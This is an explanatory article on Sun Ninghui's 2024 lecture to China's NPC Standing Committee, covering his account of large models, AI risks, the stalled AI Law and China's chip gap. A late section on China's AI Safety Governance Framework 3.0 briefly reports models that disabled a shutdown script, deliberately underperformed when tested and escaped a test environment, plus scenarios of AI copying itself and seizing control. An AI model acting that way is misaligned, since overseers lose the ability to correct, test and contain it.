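# Sun Ninghui's 2024 lecture on AI and intelligent computing to China's National People's Congress Standing Committee

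## The speaker, the audience and the account of large models

On 26 April 2024 the Chinese computer architect Sun Ninghui gave a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) titled "The Development of Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Computing". The NPC, China's legislature, meets in full session once a year, and the Standing Committee, its permanent body, passes most laws between sessions. Sun explained how large AI models work, listed the risks of AI, described where China trailed the United States, and recommended how the country should proceed. Analysts abroad read the text as a sign of how Chinese leaders think about AI.

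The lecture followed the close of the committee's ninth session, at which members had adopted a tariff law and a law on academic degrees. *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2024), a report that day by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions in half a sentence that Zhao Leji, the committee's chairman, presided over a lecture for lawmakers after the closing meeting. It does not name the speaker or the subject. Such lectures, given by invited experts to instruct members after the voting is over, are routine. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave the seventh lecture in the previous committee's series, also on AI, which is available in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Lawmakers heard another lecture after their April 2025 session, according to the National People's Congress' *Top legislature concludes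 standing committee session* (2025). Although the format is ordinary, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called a lecture on AI for lawmakers "a relatively rare event".

The NPC published the full text on its website on 30 April, according to Geopolitechs, which also published a partial English translation. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) reports that Chinese media gave the speech limited coverage. In June the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer posted Chinese text and an English translation he called "crude" in *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024). His translation is serviceable, though it turns Japan's fifth-generation computer project into a "fifth-generation aircraft", and some of its numbers are imprecise, which affects the discussion below.

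### Sun and the Institute of Computing Technology

Sun was born in Shanghai in 1968 and made his career in supercomputers. He received a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1999 and was the architect and main designer of four generations of the Dawning series, from Dawning 2000 to Dawning 5000, according to *Ninghui Sun*, a conference biography from SC19. The academy's Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing developed these machines and then the Dawning 6000. One part of the Dawning 6000, Dawning Nebulae, ranked second in the world in June 2010 with a measured speed of 1.27 petaflops (1.27 million billion operations a second). The academy describes this as the highest rank a Chinese-made supercomputer had reached at that point.

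In April 2024 Sun was a researcher at the institute, according to Geopolitechs, and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He had been sworn in on 27 January as president of the China Computer Federation, the country's main society of computer scientists (CCF, 2024). He had also previously directed the institute. An undated biography from a speakers' agency, *孙凝晖*, lists the directorship as a past post and the chair of the institute's academic committee as a current one. The biography cites papers from 2025, so Sun may have become chair after the lecture.

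The institute matters to the content of the lecture. Sun told the committee that Washington had put Huawei, Loongson, Cambricon, Sugon and Hygon on its Entity List, an export blacklist. Four of those five companies have ties to Sun's own workplace:

- **Sugon** shares its Chinese name, Shuguang, with the Dawning computers. The line began at a national centre for intelligent computing that the institute set up in 1990, whose researchers built the first machine under a state technology programme, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) relates.
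- **Loongson** makes general-purpose processors. The institute built the first Loongson chip in 2002, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Loongson-1* (2024), and founded the company with the Beijing city government in April 2010, according to WikiChip's *Loongson*.
- **Cambricon** makes AI chips. Its co-founder Chen Yunji works at the institute, as PolyU's *Prof. Yunji Chen* notes.
- **Hygon** makes server processors. Tang Zhimin, a researcher at the institute, was its general manager from 2015 to 2020 and Sugon's chief technology officer from 2012 to 2018, according to SUAT's *唐志敏Zhimin Tang*.

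The lawmakers heard about chip restrictions and the need to spend on computing infrastructure from a man who built such machines and whose colleagues had founded or run several of the affected firms. These connections do not show that Sun had a financial stake.

### From the abacus to the large model

Sun started with the abacus and took the committee through mechanical calculators, Charles Babbage's engines and Ada Lovelace's instructions for computing Bernoulli numbers. He then named four foundations of modern computing: Boolean algebra, the Turing machine, the von Neumann architecture and the transistor. (He put all four in the first half of the twentieth century, although George Boole published his algebra in 1847.)

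Sun divided modern computing into three eras. The first, from 1950 to 1970, centred on the machine, as engineers settled the basic design of computers and made the parts smaller and more reliable. The second, from 1980 to 2020, centred on people. The internet connected them through their terminals to distant data centres, and companies such as Amazon rented out processing capacity as a cloud service. The third, which began in 2020, adds things, meaning physical devices of every sort with networking and some intelligence built in. Sun also counted five successful kinds of computing platform: supercomputers, business servers, personal computers, smartphones and the computers embedded in equipment. In his view, a sixth kind, designed around AI, had not yet taken shape. This point leads into his later advice, because China could still help to define a platform that nobody has settled.

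"Intelligent computing" is Sun's term for AI techniques together with the machines that run them, and he divided its history into four stages. The first was the general-purpose automatic computer of 1946. Sun said Alan Turing and John von Neumann had hoped for a machine that thinks like a brain, but the result was one that calculates automatically. The second, which he dated to 1990, was the expert system, a program that draws logical conclusions from facts and rules written down by specialists. Sun said it failed because the number of steps explodes as problems grow more complex and because nobody can write down all of common sense. The third stage, from about 2014, was deep learning, in which a neural network (a large web of simple numerical units) learns from examples. The fourth, from 2020, is the large model, which generates text, images, speech and video, whereas earlier systems mostly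 sorted and recognised them.

These dates fit the history of hardware, and of Sun's institute in particular, better than the history of ideas. Edward Feigenbaum, whom Sun named as the leading figure in expert systems, was building such systems in the 1960s, and deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012. But the institute's intelligent computing centre opened in 1990, and in 2014 a team there published DianNao, a design for a deep-learning processor; *孙凝晖* lists the paper among Sun's works. Sun told the lawmakers that the institute had proposed the world's first deep-learning processor architecture in 2013. The Institute of Computing Technology's *研究员/正高级工程师*, a staff page, makes a similar claim for the chip that Chen Yunji's group later developed. The claim to be first depends on a narrow definition, since Clément Farabet, Yann LeCun and colleagues had described NeuFlow,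 a processor for running vision networks, in 2011.

Sun also made a slip in explaining how a network learns. Using face recognition as an example, he correctly said that training feeds in labelled pictures and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the right answer becomes very probable. But he added that the more probable the right answer, the larger the parameters, which is wrong. Training raises or lowers each parameter to reduce the error, and an accurate network need not have larger parameters than a poor one.

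### How ChatGPT learned to answer

Sun's three-step outline of ChatGPT's training is sound. In the first step, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from an enormous body of writing, and a training program compares each guess with the actual word and adjusts the parameters slightly. The resulting base model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the second step, instruction tuning, engineers train it further on pairs of instructions and good replies written by people. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created its reward function by having people rank alternative answers and training a second model to predict the rankings.

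Sun said the purpose of the last step was to gradually align the model with human values. The method directly trains the model only to give the kind of answers that a company's hired raters prefer under its guidelines. Sun also said ChatGPT was based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but OpenAI built it on a later model from the GPT-3.5 series.

Sun told the committee that large models succeed because they are large in parameters, data and computing power. His figures are for GPT-3, and each can be checked against the paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Tom Brown and colleagues (2020).

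| | Sun's figure | What Brown and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 170 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 300 billion words, 570 gigabytes | 300 billion tokens read in training; 570 gigabytes for the filtered web portion of the collection |
| Chips | over ten thousand V100s | V100s, on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft; no number given |

The rounding of the parameter count is harmless. The text figure is a count of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, mislabelled as words. A token of English averages about three quarters of a word, so GPT-3 was trained on roughly 225 billion words. The translation in Backer gives the number of chips as "tens of thousands", but Sun's phrase, 上万块, means ten thousand or a little over. The number probably comes from a machine with 10,000 such processors that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in 2020.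 It is unknown whether GPT-3 used the whole machine.

Sun added that 300 billion words is equivalent to all the English text on the internet. This is the only claim in the technical account that is wrong by a wide margin. Brown and colleagues filtered their 570 gigabytes from 45 terabytes of web text, about eighty times as much, though much of what they discarded was duplicate or junk. But the claim is wrong even if only clean text is counted. In April 2024, the month of the lecture, the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a collection of cleaned and de-duplicated English web pages that holds about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times what GPT-3 was trained on. A legislator who believed Sun would conclude that developers had used up the English web in 2020, when they had used only a small fraction of it.

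### Two to three months on thousands of chips

Sun said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters usually takes two to three months on thousands or even tens of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. A rough calculation tests this for GPT-3. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. The total is therefore

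6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second. Training runs lose much of that to moving data, so a reasonable assumption is 30% of the peak, or 37.5 trillion. At that rate, a thousand V100s would need about 97 days, and ten thousand would need about 10.

Two to three months fits GPT-3 on about 1,100 to 1,600 chips. It does not fit the ten thousand that Sun gave for the same model a few sentences earlier, unless those chips ran at only 3 to 5% of their peak. Two to three months is a good estimate for later models, though, because developers began to train them on far more text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released three months after the lecture, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take roughly 69 days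 on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips at about 40% of peak.

### Sudden gains and smooth curves

Sun said large models had brought three changes, including an explosion in demand for computing power and pressure on jobs. According to Sun, the demand for computing power had lifted Nvidia's market value to nearly two trillion dollars. On jobs, Sun relied on a Peking University study of the Chinese labour market that put accounting, sales and clerical work among the occupations AI could affect most. The study did not measure actual job losses.

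Sun used the name of the first change, the "scaling law", for two different ideas. One is that a model's abilities rise rapidly once the number of parameters passes some threshold, for reasons he called unclear and highly controversial. The other is that performance rises steadily, in a "log-linear" relation to parameters, data and computing power, so developers can keep improving a model by enlarging it.

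Only the slope is what researchers call a scaling law. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI set it out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts the next token, and found that it falls as a power of size:

loss ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076

provided that data and computing power do not hold the model back. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 16% again. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line. The gains are dependable and increasingly expensive. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), finding that developers should increase data in step with parameters, at about twenty tokens for each. GPT-3 had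 fewer than two. Sun's emphasis on parameter counts, and his remark that GPT-4 had reached the order of one to ten trillion of them (a number OpenAI has never published), belong to the older view.

The jumps are called emergent abilities, a term from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere. They collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time will get the whole answer right 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it will get the whole answer right 59% of the time. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore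 shows a leap when the underlying skill has risen steadily.

That reply removed much of the mystery, and Sun's "highly controversial" was a fair description of the debate in April 2024. The jumps still matter, since a user who needs a correct sum needs the whole answer to be right. A smooth fall in loss also gives little indication of which practical ability will arrive when. The slope has held up better as a forecasting tool. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But scaling may not sustain progress indefinitely. In January 2025, Li Guojie, the chief scientist of Sun's own institute, included whether the scaling law has hit a ceiling among the questions of general concern he discussed in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (Li, 2025). By then developers had also improved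 models by having them reason at length before answering, which uses computing power that Sun's three variables do not include.

### Four frontiers and a bet about consciousness

Sun expected progress in four directions. One was multimodal models, which would process images and sound by turning them into tokens, as language models do with text. Another was video generation, where OpenAI's Sora, released in February 2024, had extended clips from a few seconds to a minute. Sun thought Sora mattered most because it showed basic features of a "world model", a system that represents everyday physics well enough to predict what happens next, though he granted that many problems remained. A third was embodied intelligence, meaning robots and driverless cars whose movements are controlled by a large model instead of hand-written rules.

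Sun was boldest about the fourth, AI for research. He said computers had so far only assisted and verified, and asked whether AI could lead some discoveries, such as finding laws of physics, predicting protein structures, designing chips and synthesising drugs. (DeepMind's AlphaFold had largely answered the question for protein structures by 2021.) He said models might attain an imagination like Einstein's if they could move from inference to reasoning, and that this would be the real disruption.

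Sun was guarded about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He called it a very challenging and controversial topic and, instead of making a forecast, described a bet between the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Christof Koch on whether science would explain within 25 years how the brain produces consciousness. Chalmers won in 2023, after six laboratories had tested two rival theories and the results had fully matched neither. Sun's account is right in substance, but he described both theories as current when the bet was made in 1998. One of them, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the structure of neural connections, dates from 2004.

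Sun concluded that looking for answers directly in the nervous system is difficult, because AI researchers do not yet understand intelligence well enough even on the large scale, whereas physicists understood the large-scale world thoroughly before they turned to the quantum one. He moved from general intelligence to consciousness without distinguishing them. A machine might do every kind of intellectual work without feeling anything, and the bet has no bearing on when such a machine will arrive. Backer counted machine consciousness as a fifth part of Sun's programme for AI development and a "critical task". Sun's text does not support that, because he listed four frontiers, set AGI apart from them, gave no date for it and proposed no work towards it.

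## The risks Sun named and the law Sun asked for

After describing the technology, Sun discussed its "security risks" (the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security). He divided them into false AI-generated content on the internet and the untrustworthiness of large models, and said both needed technical measures and regulation.

### False content and the cases behind it

Sun described five forms of false content: digital doubles of real people, forged videos of leaders, fake news produced for profit, fraud with a cloned face or voice, and indecent images, especially of public figures. He illustrated most of these with cases, though some fit better than others.

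The digital double was "AI Yoon", a talking likeness of Yoon Suk-yeol, who won South Korea's presidential election in 2022. In the text that Backer posted, Sun says a local company built it from 20 hours of audio and video and more than 3,000 specially recorded sentences, and that campaign staff wrote its lines. Agence France-Presse had reported the same details in February 2022, except that it said the 20 hours consisted of those sentences. But nobody impersonated Yoon, who sat for the recordings and whose own campaign put the avatar online as "AI Yoon". Voters heard words he had not spoken, as they do whenever a campaign issues a statement.

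Sun cited two forged videos. In one, made by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to teach the public about such forgeries, Richard Nixon announces that the first Moon landing has failed. In the other, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, tells troops to surrender. Hackers placed that video on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in March 2022, and Zelensky answered with a genuine video the same day.

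The figure of 277 fake news sites as of 30 June 2023 matches a running count by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. NewsGuard counted sites that published machine-written articles with little or no human oversight and passed them off as ordinary journalism, whether or not the articles were false. Many of the sites published filler to earn advertising money. The count does not support Sun's claim that these sites seriously disrupted social order.

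The $35 million fraud is Sun's strongest case. Forbes found it in 2021 in a court filing by investigators from the United Arab Emirates, who wanted American help tracing part of the money. In early 2020, the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company took a call from someone who sounded like a director of the parent firm, received e-mails that seemed to confirm an acquisition, and began the transfers. Sun gives the correct sum and place, but the finding that the criminals cloned the director's voice rests on the investigators' word. The better-known Hong Kong case of early 2024 is a separate fraud, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

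Sun concluded that China urgently needed technology to detect forgeries. China's regulators have since relied more on labels than on detection, and in September 2025 they began requiring providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

### Models that cannot be trusted

Sun said that large models present falsehoods as fact, write from the standpoint of Western values, and act as traps for sensitive data, and that users can easily steer them into producing harmful content. Developers widely acknowledge the factual errors and the ease of manipulation. The claims about Western values and sensitive data need more careful examination.

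A 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues supports the claim about values. It compared the answers of five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries and territories and found the answers closest to the outlook of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But Sun went further and complained of "political bias and wrong speech", which is a judgement by the Chinese state's standards. Rules in force since August 2023 make those standards binding by requiring generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values".

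Sun argued that ChatGPT adds what users type to its training material, which lets the US side collect Chinese text unavailable through public channels and master "Chinese knowledge" that China itself may not possess. OpenAI did train on consumers' conversations by default, although users could opt out from April 2023 and it did not train on business customers' data unless they agreed. Such leaks also happen. In 2023, Samsung restricted its staff's use of tools like ChatGPT after engineers pasted in source code. The argument is weaker on the scale of collection, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Sun also did not explain how OpenAI's data would reach "the US side".

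As a remedy, Sun called for technology to supervise large models and for "our own" trustworthy models. The Geopolitechs translation omits the words "our own", which appear in the Chinese text. They matter because a Chinese model would keep Chinese data at home and follow Chinese political rules. It would still produce false statements and be open to manipulation, much as a foreign model is.

### Dangers missing from the list

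Sun did not mention the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems, or that AI might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. He came closest when he said that users can lure models into producing "harmful content", which he did not specify, and when he briefly mentioned human values while outlining how ChatGPT was trained.

A charitable explanation is that Sun was addressing legislators and chose harms they could already legislate on. By April 2024, voice fraud had victims and forged videos had circulated, but machines that resist their operators were largely theoretical. The section also leads straight into a list of existing rules, which fits a briefing for lawmakers.

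This explains the silence on loss of control better than the silence on AI-assisted hacking and pathogen design. Those two risks fell within fields where the committee had already legislated, since China has had a Cybersecurity Law since 2017 and a Biosecurity Law since 2021. The subjects were not obscure either. In November 2023 the Chinese government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern and discussed problems of control. The 2021 ethics norms, which Sun cited to the committee, include a principle that AI must always remain under human control. A scholars' draft of the AI Law from 16 March 2024, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has an article on a "Principle of Human Intervention" that would require developers to set up human supervision and audits.

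The text therefore fits better with a view of AI security centred on content, and Geopolitechs described the risks at the time as "primarily content security risks". Eight of the nine items concern the content of AI-made material or how people use it. The description is incomplete, because fraud is also a crime against property and data leakage has nothing to do with content. Sun gave no reason for the selection, and a short passage in a lecture mostly about computing is weak evidence of what he thought about dangers he did not discuss.

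### What the law was to contain

Sun told the committee that technical measures would not be enough without legislation. He listed China's ethics norms, a 2022 standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms, and the cyberspace regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) and generative AI. For comparison, he cited the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act and the US "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a White House paper with no legal force.

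None of the Chinese documents on the list is a statute passed by the legislature. Under Chinese law, a ministry's own rules can impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, while a statute can set heavier penalties and bind every agency and court.

Sun asked for the AI Law to come quickly and gave its purposes in one long sentence:

- AI should follow the common values of humanity and promote "human-machine harmony and friendship".
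- Policy should favour research, development and application.
- There should be reasonable systems of disclosure and of audit and evaluation, so that people understand how AI works and reaches decisions.
- The law should settle who is responsible for the security of an AI system, so that the authorities can trace the responsible party and obtain redress.
- China should promote international rules that are fair, reasonable, open and inclusive.

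Backer found the phrase about harmony "quite remarkable" and thought it might signal a distinctive approach to generative AI. The phrase was more likely borrowed, since the 2021 ethics norms use nearly the same words about common values and human-machine harmony.

The demand for disclosure is hard to meet in full. A developer can report what data went into a model and how it did in tests, and an auditor can check both. Neither can yet fully explain why a network with hundreds of billions of parameters produced a particular answer. This also complicates liability, because a court will struggle to divide the blame for a harmful answer if it cannot tell whether the answer came from the training data, the developer's safeguards or the user's instructions. Sun did not say how the law should divide it.

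### The AI Law since 2023

Sun was urging the committee to speed up work that the government had already promised. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI Law among the bills it would prepare for the Standing Committee, according to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023). The cabinet listed it again for 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). Ten days before the lecture, scholars from several institutions published the second version of a model law, under which developers would need a licence for activities on a "negative list" and would only have to register the rest.

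In 2025 the cabinet and the Standing Committee dropped the named bill from their plans and referred instead to legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one statute or a series of amendments. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, denied that the project had stalled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that AI calls for changes across the legal system, such as revising the Road Traffic Safety Law to cover assisted driving. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less flattering account, in which the government had grown much more cautious and academic debate had little influence on policy. The newsletter had already given the likely reason in 2024, which was that the leadership was mainly concerned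 with reviving the economy and restoring entrepreneurs' confidence.

The Standing Committee began by amending an older statute, as Zhang's argument would predict. In October 2025 it added an article to the Cybersecurity Law under which the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring. The article took effect in January 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes it as a statutory basis for later, more specific rules. Both are right, and a company could ignore Sun's concerns about disclosure or redress without violating the article.

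*全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. AI legislation appears among the preparatory projects, alongside taxation, support for farming and online abuse. "Relevant parties" are to do research and drafting on these subjects, with review if circumstances warrant. In March the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told Global Times (2026) that such legislation was difficult for the whole world and had to balance regulation against protection.

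MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet, by contrast, promised in May to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, promised specifically to speed up the AI Law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, an official of the same agency, said on 3 November that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, added that China still had no unified national AI law.

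Meanwhile, scholars kept drafting their own proposals. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a short "AI Basic Law" that a group at Nanjing University proposed in April, which would set general principles as a basis for more detailed regulations. A Zhejiang University draft followed in October. Wang's word "foundational" would fit a short law like the Nanjing proposal, but "comprehensive" suggests a longer one. No official draft is public, so it is unclear which form the law would take.

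At its session that closed on 6 November, the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctic activities and other subjects, but none on AI. It did ratify the agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). More than two and a half years after the lecture, the legislature had therefore made more progress on Sun's request for international rules than on the request for a prompt AI Law.

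### Loss of control enters the regulators' documents

The dangers Sun left out appeared in official documents within five months. In September 2024, a national standards committee known as TC260, under the cyberspace regulator, issued the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework covers the misuse of AI for weapons knowledge and does not rule out that a future system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls this China's first explicit scenario of the kind. Nothing indicates that the committee was responding to the lecture.

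In the second version, released in September 2025, the drafters added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found a continued focus on information and content alongside the fuller treatment of catastrophic risks. However, a Chinese standard on emergency response, issued at about the same time, refers to the most severe risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI.

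In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies addressed the concern more practically, in joint guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for users. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, lists more risks than Sun did. It includes counterparts to all four of Sun's complaints about large models: invented facts, training data that distorts a model's values, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and leaks of sensitive information. It also covers models that depart from what their makers intend. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were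 being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The framework treats autonomous cyberattacks as a separate risk and warns that AI's growing ability to improve itself may outpace human foresight and control.

Risks that were largely theoretical in April 2024 had by then appeared in reported incidents, which partly explains the change. The same document still makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and it is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a broadcast interview reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could measure companies against it, and that companies might follow it to win users' trust.

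## China's computing difficulties and Sun's three choices

After asking for a law, Sun described four difficulties facing Chinese AI, which he blamed partly on American "suppression", and presented three choices to the committee. He expected the American lead to last a long time, so the choices are largely about where China could compete despite it.

### The four difficulties

Sun said the first difficulty was that China was in "tracking mode", trailing the United States in top researchers, basic algorithms, large models, training data and computing power. He gave no figures for this.

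The second difficulty was chips. The United States had banned the sale to China of Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 processors, and companies on the Entity List could not use advanced chip manufacturing. Sun said the processes that China could run in large volume were two to three generations behind the best in the world, as was the performance of its core chips. A footnote to the lecture gives TSMC's 3-nanometre process as the most advanced, and the generations before it were 5, 7 and 14 nanometres. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones since 2023, in limited numbers. The process gap is therefore two generations if SMIC's output counts as large volume and three if it does not.

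The third difficulty was software. Most AI programs run on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and Sun called it a de facto monopoly. According to the Chinese text that Backer posted, nearly 20,000 people were developing CUDA, 20 times the staff of all Chinese AI chip companies combined. By the same account, CUDA had 550 development kits, over a hundred times as many as the Chinese companies had, and Nvidia spent $5 billion a year, dozens of times as much as they did. Chinese frameworks for writing models, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle, had a tenth as many developers as foreign ones.

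The imbalance was real, but Sun's numbers do not measure quite what he said they did. Nvidia reported 19,532 research and development employees in January 2023, including chip designers, so "nearly 20,000" is probably its whole research staff. The $5 billion is close to its entire research budget for the year to January 2022, which had grown to $8.7 billion two years later. The staff comparison cannot be right, because a twentieth of 20,000 is 1,000, and Cambricon alone employed about that many.

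The fourth difficulty was the cost of extending AI to other industries. Chinese companies used it mainly on the internet and in some defence work, and each new industry required much custom engineering that the next customer could not reuse.

Sun thought the division of Chinese companies into rival camps was a "more serious" weakness in the software industry than its shortage of staff and money. China had products at every layer, from applications down to chips, but nobody had made the layers fit together. Bao Yungang and Sun (2022) had already complained in *Opportunities and Challenges of Building CPU Ecosystem with Open-source Mode* that Chinese institutes and leading firms had failed to join forces on open chips and were wasting money on duplicate work.

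Some companies have since tried to cooperate. In September 2025 Sugon and more than 20 other firms released a shared architecture for AI computing, according to SMM's *Sugon Unveils China's First AI Computing Open Architecture & Supercluster System* (2025). *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (Chen, 2026) reports that T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, made its AI software open source in July 2026. But the companies behind these two open systems could also form two more camps. In mid-2026 Chinese laboratories were still losing engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

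### How far behind are the chips?

Later estimates of the chip gap differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were one generation behind American ones. The same month, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said Chinese chip design was one and a half to two years behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap would grow. Sacks wanted American companies to sell more abroad and McGuire wanted to keep the export controls, so each man's estimate supported the policy he favored. In *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望*, a 2026 review in a Chinese engineering journal, Wu Hequan and colleagues still list lagging chip processes and dependence on foreign high-end software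 among the industry's weaknesses.

Huawei's response was to connect more chips. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 of its 910C processors and delivers 300 petaflops, according to Lu (2025), in *Co-build an open source ecosystem in the era of artificial intelligence*. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a comparable system, delivers about 180 petaflops from 72 chips. That works out at

300 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.78 petaflops for each Huawei chip, and 180 ÷ 72 = 2.5 for each Nvidia chip.

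The Huawei system is faster because it has five times as many chips, although each is about a third as fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it also uses roughly four times the electricity. China can supply the power, but making that many more chips is harder while its advanced factories are short of foreign equipment.

Before the American rule of 19 November 2026, Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories had learned to live with the shortage, which it described as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sun spoke only of chips that China could not buy, but the difficulty now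 extends to renting them. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Beijing laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

### Systems A, B and C

The first choice Sun described was among three "technical systems". He used the term for the whole chain of standards and intellectual property that ties materials and manufacturing to chips, system software and applications. These parts are so tightly linked that a country cannot easily replace one alone.

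| | What it is | Sun's case for it | Drawbacks Sun named |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Catch up with the US-led system and stay compatible with it | More realistic; most Chinese internet companies already do this | US limits on manufacturing and chip bandwidth; no unified domestic software base; too little good Chinese data; the gap may widen |
| System B | A closed Chinese system for fields such as the military, meteorology and justice | Complete and controllable; works with mature domestic manufacturing and specialised models | Cannot gather most of China's own strength; hard to take abroad |
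| System C | An open system built with the rest of the world | Breaks monopolies; lets every company make its own chips cheaply; one shared software base | None |

Sun never ranked the three, but the empty cell and his wording are strong signs that he favoured System C. He described A and B as paths companies had taken, but said of C that Chinese companies "should" become major contributors to open technology combining AI with RISC-V. C also fits the aim he set before listing the choices, which was to make AI affordable for poorer Chinese people and for the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

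His record points the same way. He published an essay on the spirit of open source in 2021, and he and Bao argued in their article that open chips could break a few foreign companies' hold on processors. His institute also had an interest in open chips. It developed Xiangshan, an open-source RISC-V processor, and its deputy director, Bao, sat on the board of the international RISC-V foundation.

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of commands that a processor can carry out. Intel and AMD control the x86 instruction set, whereas anyone may use or extend RISC-V without paying a licence fee. Using RISC-V also removes the danger that a foreign owner will withdraw a chip designer's licence.

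A RISC-V chip needs the same factories as any other, so the American restrictions that Sun counted against System A slow System C as well. This is the most serious gap in his comparison. Design tools are another weak point, as Bao and Sun explained in 2022 when they divided open chips into three levels. At the first level, only the instruction set is open. The second adds the processor design, and the third adds the tools engineers use to create that design. They placed Xiangshan near but below the third level because its developers still relied heavily on commercial design software. American companies dominate that market, and in 2025 the US government blocked their sales to China for several weeks.

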